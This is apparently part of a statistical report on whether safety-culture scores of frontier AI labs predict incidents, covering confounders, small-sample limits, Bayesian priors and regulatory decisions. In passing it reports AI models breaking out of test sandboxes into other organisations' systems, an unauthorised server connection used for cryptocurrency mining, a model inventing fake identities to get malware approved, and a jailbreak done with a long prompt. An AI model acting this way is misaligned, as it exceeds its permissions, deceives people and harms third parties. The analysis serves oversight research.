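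## Confounding by size, resources and disclosure

Labs differ in much besides culture, so a regulator that compared culture scores with incident counts could draw the wrong conclusion even if it had a complete list of incidents at every lab. A confounder is a third factor that affects both the culture score and the criterion (here, the incident count), and so creates or hides a relation between them. For example, a rich lab can pay people to write the safety policies that outside graders look for. It also trains more models and runs more tests, which gives it more chances to have an accident. Its score and its incident count could both be high even if its culture were average.

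| Confounder | How it can affect the score | How it can affect recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and revenue | Money pays for policy teams, audits and written procedures | More projects and people mean more that can go wrong |
| Model capability | Companies publish more safety material about leading models | Only a capable model can break into another organisation |
| Volume of use | Press attention gives graders more evidence | More users can come to harm |
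| Amount of testing | Graders reward tests for dangerous capabilities | Each test is a chance for a model to escape |
| Ability to detect incidents | Graders reward monitoring | Undetected incidents never enter the record |
| Willingness or duty to disclose | Graders reward transparency | Undisclosed incidents never reach researchers |
| Country | Graders may know some legal systems better than others | Reporting laws and press coverage differ |

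Nobody seems to have measured these confounding paths for frontier labs, but some of them are visible in the AI Safety Index. Its Risk Assessment domain covers how thoroughly a company tests its models, and its Information Sharing domain covers how much the company discloses. The Future of Life Institute also describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google. A company with few users would face fewer such lawsuits even if its chatbot were just as harmful.

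Country is harder to deal with. The institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of publishing voluntary policies. This may have reduced the bias, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral, the French company that came last, said the Index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. If so, open release is another confounder, because it lowers a company's score and also means the company sees fewer of the incidents its models cause when they run on other people's computers.

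### How a confounder creates a correlation

Suppose that resources have a correlation of 0.7 with the culture score and 0.6 with the number of incidents, and that culture has no effect on incidents at all. A lab whose resources are one standard deviation above average will then tend to score 0.7 standard deviations above average and to have 0.6 standard deviations more incidents. The correlation between score and incidents is the product of the two:

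0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

A study of nine labs would have about a 20% chance of finding this false relation significant, compared with 9% for a real relation of the benchmark size, 0.24. With 100 labs, the chance of finding the false relation significant would rise to 99%.

The sign of the spurious correlation between safety culture scores and incidents depends on how resources affect incidents. If money mainly buys better security, resources and incidents might correlate at −0.6, and the spurious correlation would be −0.42. A developer could then present the score as a better predictor than the climate surveys used in other industries, even though it only measures the developer's wealth.

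The partial correlation, used earlier to allow for a site's past accidents, can allow for resources in the same way. In the first example, the formula's numerator is 0.42 − 0.42 = 0, so the false relation disappears. The formula can also reveal a relation that a confounder has hidden. Suppose better culture goes with fewer incidents among developers with equal resources, with a partial correlation of −0.24. The raw correlation would be 0.42 − 0.24 × 0.57 = +0.28, where 0.57 is the formula's denominator. A researcher who ignored resources would conclude that a useful score predicted incidents in the wrong direction.

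### Controlling for confounders with nine labs

Each control variable costs one degree of freedom, the number of observations left over after estimating everything else. Nine labs leave seven degrees of freedom for an ordinary correlation and four for a correlation with three controls. The smallest significant correlation is

t / √(t² + degrees of freedom)

where t is the significance threshold of the t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails that applies to small samples. With seven degrees of freedom, t is 2.365 and the threshold is 0.67. With four, t is 2.776 and the threshold is 0.81.

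| Control variables | Degrees of freedom | Smallest significant partial correlation | True partial correlation needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0 | None | None |

A regression that controlled for all seven confounders would have to estimate nine coefficients from nine labs. It would fit the data perfectly whether or not the safety culture measure was related to outcomes, so it could not test that relationship.

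Another problem is collinearity, which occurs when two variables rise and fall together so closely that the data can't separate their effects. In the July 2026 Index, the Governance and Accountability grade is the closest to a culture score, and the Information Sharing grade is a rough measure of disclosure. Converted to grade points, the two have a correlation of about 0.95 across the nine companies. Controlling for Information Sharing leaves only 11% of the variation in the governance grade (1 − 0.945² ≈ 0.11). The standard error of the governance grade's estimated effect on incidents would then be about three times what it would be if the two grades were unrelated.

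About 40% of that remaining variation comes from Meta, whose governance grade was higher than expected from its Information Sharing grade. Any conclusion about governance after allowing for disclosure would therefore depend largely on one company.

It is also unclear which factors to control for, because culture may affect some of them. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its researchers had raised safety concerns. If a cautious culture leads a lab to hold back its most capable models, and this prevents accidents, then controlling for the capability of released models would remove a real benefit of culture from the estimate. But leaving capability out would let it confound the comparison. Researchers might be able to estimate both paths with a few hundred labs, but nine are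 far too few.

### The four highest-graded companies

The four highest-scoring companies in the July 2026 Index all had break-ins in 2026. If the other five had none, the probability of this pattern arising by chance is 1 in 126. The Associated Press timeline, which runs to 24 October, lists no break-ins at the other five, but it covers only notable events and could have missed a minor one. Three of the five had an incident of a somewhat different kind.

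Alibaba's case is the closest. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that researchers affiliated with the company found that a model in training had connected to an outside server without permission and then tried to mine cryptocurrency. Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) says that the model, called ROME, used computer chips that Alibaba had allocated to its training. Neither account describes ROME entering another organisation's systems. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, dates from December 2025, so the incident may not have happened in 2026.

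A human attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into a European telecoms company and 13 affiliated firms, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*. The attacker had removed the model's restrictions with a 78,000-character prompt. The researcher who discovered the operation said the model was not rogue and did what its operator wanted.

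The third case involves xAI, now called SpaceXSI. A flaw in its Grok coding tool, rather than a break-in by a model, exposed private data from thousands of users and from the company itself, according to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*.

The next table shows how many sets of companies, out of all possible sets with the same number of companies, have an average score at least as high as that of the companies with an incident.

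| Events that count | Companies with an event | Chance of such high scores if incidents were random |
|---|---|---|
| A model entered another organisation's systems | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 1 in 126 (0.8%) |
| Also a model's unauthorised connection to an outside server | The same four and Alibaba Cloud | 2 in 126 (1.6%) |
| Also a break-in by a person using the company's model | The same five and DeepSeek | 5 in 84 (6.0%) |
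| Also a data leak from the company's product | The same six and xAI | 5 in 36 (13.9%) |

The result is significant under the two narrowest definitions but not under the two broadest. But the broad definitions are less reliable because they would need an equally thorough search for misuse and leaks at Z.ai and Mistral.

Databases can blur these distinctions. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, groups the Chinese company Moonshot with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Bloomberg's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 left a British government test environment but did not try to breach other companies' websites. Moonshot isn't in the Index, but if it were, a researcher relying on the summary would probably record a break-in that didn't happen.

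The 0.8% is also misleading because somebody calculated it after noticing the pattern. A researcher could equally have ranked the companies by the governance grade, the whistleblowing score or an earlier edition of the Index.

The earlier edition, from December 2025, is the better choice because it came before all of these break-ins. The July edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026, after the first known break-ins by Anthropic's models in April and by Google's in May. The December edition ranked Meta sixth of eight companies. Using its scores, 3 of the 70 possible sets of four companies have an average at least as high as the four with break-ins. That is 4.3%, or 8.6% in a two-sided test, so the result is no longer significant unless the researcher predicted its direction, and few people would have predicted that better grades go with more break-ins.

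Finally, the Index's reviewers can see little of how secure a company's test environments are. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend to protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. A company could therefore earn the highest grade for running many hacking tests while isolating them badly.

### Explanations other than culture

A researcher's count of incidents at a lab is the product of four quantities:

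recorded incidents = tests run × incidents per test × share detected × share disclosed

Only the second has much to do with how carefully a lab runs its tests. The two labs below are invented.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Incidents per test | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Actual incidents | 5 | 4 |
| Share detected | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 25% |
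| Expected number of recorded incidents | 4 | 0.5 |

Lab B is four times as dangerous per test, but Lab A's public record looks eight times worse.

Each of these quantities probably differs between real labs. All four companies with break-ins had Irregular test their models, and OpenAI had the best Risk Assessment record in the Index partly because of its varied external testing. The same activity that led to some of the break-ins therefore also raised Index scores. This isn't the whole explanation, because the same four companies still come top without the Risk Assessment and Information Sharing domains, although Meta's lead over Alibaba Cloud shrinks from 0.45 points to about 0.15.

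A lab can report only the break-ins it has noticed, so a lab that never audited its tests would have a clean record even if break-ins had occurred. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that Anthropic found its April break-ins only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to audit its own tests. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official quoted in the article, said that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking, and that "we actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is".

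Disclosure differs even among the four companies. Google confirmed its May break-ins in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, so a study in August would have recorded no incidents for Google. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and most of the 80 may not have been successful attacks. If it is true, a lab that had the same number of incidents and published all of them would appear to have about three times as many as OpenAI.

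OpenAI's disclosures also depend on the criteria it chooses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, quotes the company as saying that it has notified dozens of third parties, starting with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service. He adds that OpenAI lets those organisations decide whether to go public. Irregular would not say whether the fault in its tests had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Some of the zeros among the other five companies could therefore be missing data.

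A company may even have a commercial reason to disclose. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said that OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking skills conveniently served as an advertisement, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in criticising American companies, but the incentive is plausible, though it would apply mainly to labs with impressive models.

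The explanations can be separated with the right data, most of which are confidential.

| Explanation for the pattern | What should be true if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The top four run more hacking tests | Break-ins per test are similar at all nine companies | Number, difficulty and network set-up of each company's tests |
| Their models are more capable | Weaker models fail to break out of the same environment | Identical tests of every company's models |
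| They detect more | Audits find similar break-ins at the other five | Independent review of test logs, and reports from victims |
| They disclose more | Confidential records show similar break-ins at the other five | Reports filed with regulators |
| They are less careful | The top four have more break-ins even with equal tests, models and logging | All of the above |

These explanations can all be partly right. The last one would count against the Index, because the companies it ranks highest would be the least careful in one important respect.

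### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to divide incidents by exposure, such as the number of tests, users or staff. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in about 1 in 23,500 test runs. If another lab had the same underlying rate and ran 10,000 similar tests, it would have a 65% chance of no break-ins at all. By the rule of three, it would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in to show that its rate was probably lower than Anthropic's, even if the runs were independent. The right denominator also depends on the type of incident. Break-ins depend on hacking tests and harm to users depends on use, so dividing both by staff numbers would make the labs with the most employees look safer.

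Identical tests by an outsider remove several confounders. Xinhua reports that 17 of the 19 out-of-scope events in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of seven models came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of tests, detection and disclosure can't easily explain this difference, because the institute did the testing, recording and publishing itself. The models more likely differ in capability or in how readily they ignore limits. Both come from the two companies at the top of the Index, which suggests that disclosure alone doesn't explain the pattern in the break-ins.

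But such a test measures models, and is only indirectly connected to a lab's culture. The institute switched off some safety filters and gave the models open internet access to find out the most they could do. A careful lab would presumably not deploy a model that way. However, training decisions affect how a model behaves under pressure. In another of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 created fake identities to persuade a person to approve malware, and Anthropic said that its newer models are less likely to act destructively, according to the Associated Press. If a lab's culture influences that kind of training, repeated outside tests would pick up some of that influence.

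Comparing each lab with itself over time removes only fixed differences. Capability, testing, detection and disclosure can still confound the comparison because they have all been changing quickly. Anthropic's audit, for example, raised its known break-ins from none to three organisations in one month, although the events were up to three months old. Comparing Anthropic with itself would show a sudden deterioration just when the company started checking more carefully. Staff might also rate safety culture higher after such an audit, which would produce a false relation between better culture and more incidents.

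A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used this reasoning to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so a hidden factor that fully explained the link would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and no one could suggest a plausible candidate.

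The same check works for correlations. A hidden confounder completely explains an observed correlation if the product of its correlations with the score and with incidents equals the observed correlation. The table shows the partial correlation that would remain if the confounder were equally strongly correlated with the score and with incidents, and made the score look better than it is.

| Confounder's correlation with score and incidents (opposite signs) | What remains of an observed −0.24 | What remains of an observed −0.70 |
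|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | +0.01 | −0.60 |
| 0.7 | +0.49 | −0.41 |

A correlation as large as the benchmark would disappear with a confounder of moderate strength, and resources or disclosure could easily be that strong. The correlation of −0.70 looks much more robust to confounding. However, with only nine labs, a correlation that large is probably exaggerated by chance. A sensitivity analysis addresses only confounding, so it would make a chance result look robust.

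The governance grade correlates at +0.89 with break-ins, coded as 1 for companies that had one and 0 for the others. The Information Sharing grade correlates at 0.945 with the governance grade and 0.849 with break-ins, and the product of these, 0.80, accounts for most of the 0.89. Controlling for Information Sharing leaves a partial correlation of (0.892 − 0.802) / 0.173, or about 0.52, which is below the 0.71 needed for significance with one control. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.29 to 0.90. Controlling for disclosure therefore removes the evidence that better-governed labs have more break-ins, but it doesn't show that they have fewer.

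### When labs score too much alike

One way to reduce confounding is to compare only labs of similar size and capability, which might include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But three labs leave one degree of freedom, which raises the correlation needed for significance to 0.997. The three also have fairly similar scores, which causes range restriction. A correlation shrinks when the subjects of a study differ little on one of the variables, just as height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players.

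If r is the correlation across the full range and u is the standard deviation of the scores in the restricted group divided by that in the full group, the correlation within the restricted group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

The December 2025 edition of the Index is an extreme example. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored between 0.98 and 1.17, a spread of 0.19 points. The standard deviation of their scores was about 11% of that for all eight companies. If scores correlated at 0.5 with incidents across the eight, they would correlate at about 0.07 among these five. Detecting a correlation that small would take well over a thousand labs.

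Researchers sometimes reverse the formula to estimate what the correlation would have been in a more varied group. The correction assumes that the relation is the same straight line across the whole range, and it multiplies the sampling error along with the correlation. It also requires a larger reference population, and frontier labs have no obvious one.

Regulation may further narrow the range of scores based on published documents. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. If the law eventually requires every lab to publish similar documents, these scores will converge even where working habits still differ. Staff surveys and random checks of what people do would be less affected, since a lab can't change their results just by publishing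 a new policy.

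## Bayesian estimates and what they can support

Nine labs are too few to show on their own whether a culture score predicts accidents. Bayesian estimation can combine their data with earlier evidence, in this case the average correlation of −0.24 between safety climate and later injuries in other industries. This method produces an estimate even when the new data are weak, so readers need to know how much of the estimate comes from the labs.

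### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the new data arrive. Here that quantity is the true correlation between a lab's culture score and its later accidents. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the correlation. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so the total probability is 1, gives the updated distribution, called the posterior. Researchers can base a prior on a meta-analysis, earlier studies of similar groups, a pilot study or expert opinion, according to *Analyzing small data sets using Bayesian estimation*, an article about trauma symptoms in burn survivors.

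Suppose nine labs show a correlation of −0.5 between their scores and their later accidents (an invented result). If there were no relation, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 17% of the time, so a significance test would find the result not significant. But the 17% is not the probability that there is no relation. A posterior gives the probability that better scores go with fewer accidents, though it depends on the prior.

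### One update worked through

The prior is a normal distribution with a mean of −0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.21, the spread across settings that Beus and colleagues estimated. These figures may not apply to AI companies. On Fisher's z scale, the labs' correlation of −0.5 becomes −0.549, with a standard error of 0.408, while the prior barely changes.

When the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves, so is the posterior. Its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the new estimate, and each weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. Lüdtke, Ulitzsch and Robitzsch (2021), in *A Comparison of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, give the general formula for many unknowns. For a single correlation it comes down to this:

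weight of the prior = 1 / 0.21² = 22.7

weight of the nine labs = 1 / 0.408² = 6.0

posterior mean = (22.7 × −0.24 + 6.0 × −0.549) / 28.7 = −0.30

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √28.7 = 0.19

The labs supply about a fifth of the information (6.0 / 28.7). The prior contributes as much information as a study of about 26 labs.

Converted back to a correlation, the estimate is still about −0.30. Its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the prior is right, runs from −0.59 to 0.06. The probability that better scores go with fewer accidents is 95%, but it was already 87% under the prior alone. The standard deviation has only fallen from 0.21 to 0.19, so the data from the nine labs added very little information.

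If the nine labs had instead shown a correlation of +0.5, with better-scoring labs tending to have more accidents, the posterior mean would be −0.07. The researchers would still put a 66% probability on better scores going with fewer accidents.

The standard error also accounts only for chance. If the labs' resources or disclosure habits distort the observed correlation, the posterior will be distorted too.

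### The same data under three priors

Someone who doubts that culture scores predict accidents at frontier labs could use a sceptical prior with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. A very wide prior, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, would let the labs' data dominate the result. The next table uses data from the same nine labs with each prior.

| Prior | Prior mean and standard deviation | Labs' share of the information | Posterior mean and standard deviation (z scale) | Correlation and 95% credible interval | Probability that better scores go with fewer accidents |
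|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | −0.24, 0.21 | 21% | −0.30, 0.19 | −0.30 (−0.59 to 0.06) | 95% |
| Sceptical | 0, 0.21 | 21% | −0.11, 0.19 | −0.11 (−0.45 to 0.25) | 73% |
| Very wide | 0, 1 | 86% | −0.47, 0.38 | −0.44 (−0.84 to 0.26) | 89% |

The strongest of the three estimates is about four times the weakest. All three intervals include zero.

Data from the labs also can't show which prior is better. An observed correlation of −0.5 is about 1.6 times as probable under the benchmark prior as under the sceptical one. Someone who thought the two priors equally probable beforehand should give the benchmark prior a probability of about 62% after seeing that correlation.

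The very wide prior is not neutral, because it gives a 44% probability to a true correlation stronger than 0.65, positive or negative, and 0.65 was at the extreme end of what the benchmark studies suggest. Using this prior means assuming that very strong correlations are quite likely, which hardly any safety researcher would believe.

Priors have a similar effect on real data. Lüdecke, Makowski and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing informative priors in Bayesian regression models*, studied 526 hospital patients to find out whether severe dementia raises the risk of a fall. Few patients had both severe dementia and a fall. A standard analysis gave an odds ratio of 8.87, so the odds of a fall were almost nine times as high with severe dementia, but the confidence interval ran from 1.66 to 165. The researchers then tried priors with three centres and three widths.

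| Centre of the prior | Odds ratio with a wide prior | With a narrow prior | With a very narrow prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effect, from earlier research (odds ratio of 3.5) | 8.36 | 4.01 | 3.59 |
| No effect | 6.90 | 1.85 | 1.23 |
| Opposite effect | 5.77 | 1.23 | 0.61 |

With a narrow prior, the same patient data can produce an estimate of either a fourfold increase in the odds or almost none. Lüdecke and colleagues recommend comparing results under several priors (a sensitivity analysis), especially for small samples. *A practical guide to adopting Bayesian analyses in clinical research* also recommends using priors that range from sceptical to optimistic and publishing every result. For nine labs, that would mean publishing the whole table, not just the −0.30.

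### Whether Bayesian methods suit small samples

Statisticians disagree about using Bayesian methods for small samples. Supporters point out that many standard methods are reliable only in large samples, whereas Bayesian methods don't assume a large sample. They add that a sensible prior rules out absurd estimates. *Analyzing small data sets using Bayesian estimation* cites a study in which a Bayesian model needed three observations per unknown quantity instead of five.

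Delfin (2023), in *Improving the stability of bivariate correlations using informative Bayesian priors*, simulated correlations in samples of 10 to 500. With a true correlation of 0.2, a 95% chance of getting the right sign required 66 observations without a prior, 35 with a moderately informative prior, and fewer than 10, about the number of frontier labs, with a highly informative one.

However, Delfin centred both of these priors on the true correlation, which nobody knows in practice, and he leaves the effect of wrong priors to future research. Showing that the correlation differs from zero was harder, and even the highly informative prior reduced the sample needed for an 80% chance of doing so only from 190 to 163. *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (2025) reports a simulation with ten units in which Bayesian methods had noticeably smaller errors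 than a simple comparison of group averages. It attributes the advantage to the prior, which was correct by design.

With small samples, Bayesian estimates can be far off when the prior is uninformative or wrong. Smid, McNeish and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts*, reviewed simulation studies of models that estimate many linked quantities at once. In small samples, the very wide priors that software uses by default could bias the estimates severely, often more than standard methods did. Only adding real prior information reduced the bias. *The Importance of Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Statistics* reports a simulation with 25 observations in which accurate priors gave coefficients within 3% of the truth on average, while priors shifted away from the truth gave coefficients between 40% too low and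 158% too high.

Zitzmann, Lüdtke and colleagues (2021), in *On the performance of Bayesian approaches in small samples*, reply that estimates from small samples should be judged by their overall accuracy rather than their bias, because a slightly biased estimate that is usually close to the truth is more useful than an unbiased one that is usually far from it. They demonstrate a Bayesian approach that is more accurate overall than the standard method.

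With nine labs, the raw correlation is typically off by about 0.41 on the z scale. The estimate with the benchmark prior is more accurate if the true correlation lies between about −0.63 and +0.26, which it probably does. If the true correlation is zero, the Bayesian estimate is typically off by 0.21, about half the error of the raw correlation.

But a researcher who ignored the labs and always answered −0.24 would miss by 0.24 in the same case, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the prior. This is fine for someone who only wants the best available guess, but it is much less useful for validation. Validation is meant to test whether the relation found in other industries also holds at frontier labs, and the estimate mostly assumes that it does. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* reaches the same conclusion about small medical trials, where a fully informative prior can make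 the result insensitive to the data.

### Asking experts for a prior

A prior can also come from people who know the field. In one example from the collection *Moving Beyond Non-informative Prior Distributions* (2022), Veen and colleagues asked experts how post-traumatic stress develops in children with burns. For frontier labs, suitable experts might include nuclear inspectors, safety psychologists and former lab employees.

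Few people can say what correlation they expect. Delfin cites a study in which researchers found it particularly difficult to state priors for complicated quantities. An easier question is "If you compared 100 random pairs of labs, in how many would the lab with the better culture score have fewer accidents?" An answer of 50 means no relation. If scores and accident rates follow bell curves, an answer of p out of 100 corresponds to a correlation of

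r = −sin(π × (p / 100 − 0.5))

Suppose an expert says 60, and is 90% sure that the number is between 48 and 70. The values 60, 48 and 70 correspond to correlations of −0.31, +0.06 and −0.59, which are −0.32, +0.06 and −0.67 on the z scale. The expert's prior therefore has a mean of −0.32. Its standard deviation is about 0.22, because a 90% interval of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide.

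Experts will give different answers. A facilitator can have them answer separately, discuss their reasons and answer again, or can average their distributions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. Test questions about accident rates at chemical plants would be easy to find, but someone who answers them well may know little about AI companies. The people who know these companies best often work for them or campaign against them.

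Every expert now knows that four of the highest-graded companies had break-ins in 2026. If an expert allows for this when stating a prior, an analyst who then updates that prior with the 2026 incidents counts them twice. The update should use only incidents that happen after the experts have stated their priors.

The researchers should then publish the prior before the data arrive, together with the score, the type of incident, the time period and the rule for incidents that share a cause. Otherwise they could choose whichever of −0.11, −0.30 and −0.47 suits them. A lab and its critics could each register a prior in advance.

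Before collecting data, researchers can also calculate which results their prior predicts, which Lüdecke and colleagues call a prior predictive check. With the benchmark prior, 95% of nine-lab studies should find a correlation between −0.81 and +0.58. Almost any result would therefore be compatible with the prior, and it is better to say so beforehand than to present an unsurprising result as confirmation.

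### Whether an unvalidated measure should guide decisions

If a culture score can't be validated properly, perhaps nobody should act on it. The argument is as follows:

1. A measure should guide decisions only if researchers have shown that it predicts the outcome.
2. Researchers cannot show this for culture scores at frontier labs.
3. Therefore, culture scores should not guide decisions about frontier labs.

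The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

The claim that safety culture measures can't be shown to be valid holds up well for whole companies. Even with Bayesian methods, someone with the sceptical prior would need data from about 65 independent labs, with an observed correlation of −0.24, to be 95% sure that better scores go with fewer accidents. Studies of teams or confidential comparisons by a regulator could provide some evidence, but they can't show that a score predicts which company will have a disaster.

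Requiring proof that a measure predicts outcomes is too strict as a general rule. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, treat validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular use of a score. That evidence can concern prediction, but it can also concern whether the questions cover the right content, whether people understand them as intended, whether the items fit together, and what happens when an organisation uses the test. Professional licensing exams rely mainly on evidence about content, partly because nobody can observe how well the candidates who failed would have done the job. The *Standards* are for tests of people, but the same reasoning applies to measures of companies.

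A plausible questionnaire isn't enough, because better scores on some kinds of climate question were associated with more injuries in the meta-analysis. The *Standards* are also more demanding when the stakes are higher. For example, they call for other relevant information besides a single test score when a decision will have a major effect on a student. The premise is therefore better stated as a requirement that the evidence for a measure be strong enough for the decision it guides.

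The practice of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fits this version, since signs of a weak culture can lead to a closer look. When inspectors find the same cultural cause behind several problems at a plant, NRC guidance tells them to consider checking a larger sample of the plant's minor violations. An agency working group has recommended that the NRC also be able to evaluate safety culture itself at plants one step below the top performance category, if circumstances warrant it.

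The regulator was already looking for these cultural causes in 2010, before Morrow and colleagues compared survey scores with plant performance. It bases its public performance categories on inspection findings and performance indicators, not a culture score. In 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The other five had to resolve one or two items of low safety significance.

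However, the nuclear example shows what a regulator does without showing that it works. The Commission decided against making safety culture part of its routine inspections, and an internal NRC review found that the programme adopted instead has not fully met its objectives.

The proposal for frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues doesn't depend on showing that a culture score predicts accidents either. It calls for auditors to check companies' claims and compare companies' practices with their own policies, regulations and best practice. An auditor doesn't need to know how strongly skipped tests correlate with disasters to establish that a lab skipped a safety test it had promised to run. The proposal's validity requirements concern whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure and whether its results carry over to real conditions.

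Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire when they no longer hold. Company boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. An uncertain culture assessment would do less harm in such a report than in a league table, because the report's readers could ask the auditor what it was based on.

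Without a culture score, regulators will still decide which labs to look at, but they will rely on press reports, reputation and resignations, which nobody has validated either.

### When weak evidence is enough

Whether weak evidence justifies an action depends on what a mistake would cost. Let G be the gain from acting against a lab that really is high-risk, and L the loss from acting against one that isn't. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the lab is high-risk is greater than

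L / (G + L)

If "high-risk" means being among the three most dangerous of the nine labs, any lab has a 33% chance of being high-risk without a score. If the score has the posterior correlation of −0.30 with true risk, a lab with one of the three lowest scores has about a 46% chance. That chance is 38% with the sceptical prior and 52% with the very wide one.

The gains and losses in the next table are invented. They are in millions of dollars and cover everyone affected. A mistaken inspection wastes staff time. A mistakenly low public ranking drives customers and recruits away from a lab and gives every lab a reason to coach its staff on the survey. A mistaken penalty adds fines and court cases, and discourages labs from admitting problems.

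| Action against a low-scoring lab | Gain if it is high-risk | Loss if it is not | Probability needed | Expected result at 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | 3 | 2 | 40% | +0.3 |
| Low place in a public ranking | 2 | 3 | 60% | −0.7 |
| Penalty | 3 | 12 | 80% | −5.1 |

At 46%, only the inspection is worthwhile. Under the sceptical prior, the inspection falls just short, at −0.1, so the choice of prior can decide a borderline case. Neither the ranking nor the penalty is justified under any prior in the table. Reaching the 80% needed for a penalty would take a correlation of about −0.9 between the score and true risk.

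The ranking is also unreliable because, with a correlation of −0.30, the better-scoring of two labs is the safer one about 60% of the time. A published ranking of nine labs would therefore put about 15 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The AI Safety Index is already a public ranking, and it is easier to defend as a description of what companies publish and do than as a forecast of accidents.

A regulator has often already decided how many labs it can afford to inspect and only needs to choose which ones. If it inspects three of the nine labs and picks them at random, it will reach one of the three riskiest on average. Picking the three lowest-scoring labs raises this to about 1.4, or 1.1 with the sceptical prior. The gain is small, but the score takes almost no effort to use once collected. The probability that lower-scoring labs tend to be safer is 5% with the benchmark prior and 27% with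 the sceptical one. In that case, the regulator would reach slightly fewer of the riskiest labs than by picking at random.

These sums may be far too small for AI. If preventing one catastrophe is worth billions, G becomes enormous, and the regulator should inspect every lab and use the score only to decide the order. An inspection can capture much of the same gain as a penalty, because inspectors can order the lab to fix what they find, and it does much less damage to a careful lab. If the regulator ignored the option of inspecting, a G that large would justify a penalty on hardly any evidence. It would even justify penalising all nine labs without looking at a score, since each has a 33% chance of being high-risk.

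The gain from an inspection may also be smaller than the table assumes. Branch and Olson's *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions* (2011), written for the nuclear regulator, found no simple way to improve a weak safety culture and reported that attempts to change organisations often fail. Inspectors can more reliably fix specific faults, such as a test system connected to the internet by mistake.

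An inspection also produces better evidence than the score did. Suppose inspectors find serious faults at 90% of high-risk labs and 10% of other labs. If they find such faults at a low-scoring lab, the probability that it is high-risk rises from 46% to 88%. With the sceptical prior, it rises from 38% to 85%, and with the very wide prior, from 52% to 91%. All three results are above the 80% needed for a penalty, so people who disagree about the culture score could still agree to impose one.

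## Borrowing evidence from other industries

The Bayesian estimate of −0.30 draws mostly on other industries because it assumes a spread of 0.21 between settings, about half the labs' own standard error. If the relation between climate and accidents varies more than that, or if frontier labs are unlike every industry in the meta-analysis, the estimate gives those industries too much weight.

### Partial pooling

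With no pooling, a researcher ignores other industries and reports the labs' own correlation, which is −0.5 in the invented example. Complete pooling instead assumes that the true correlation is the same everywhere. The nine labs would then join the 448 groups in the meta-analysis and supply about 1% of the information, so the estimate would stay at −0.24.

Partial pooling is a compromise, a weighted average of a group's own estimate and the average of similar groups. The weight on the cross-industry average is

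s² / (s² + t²)

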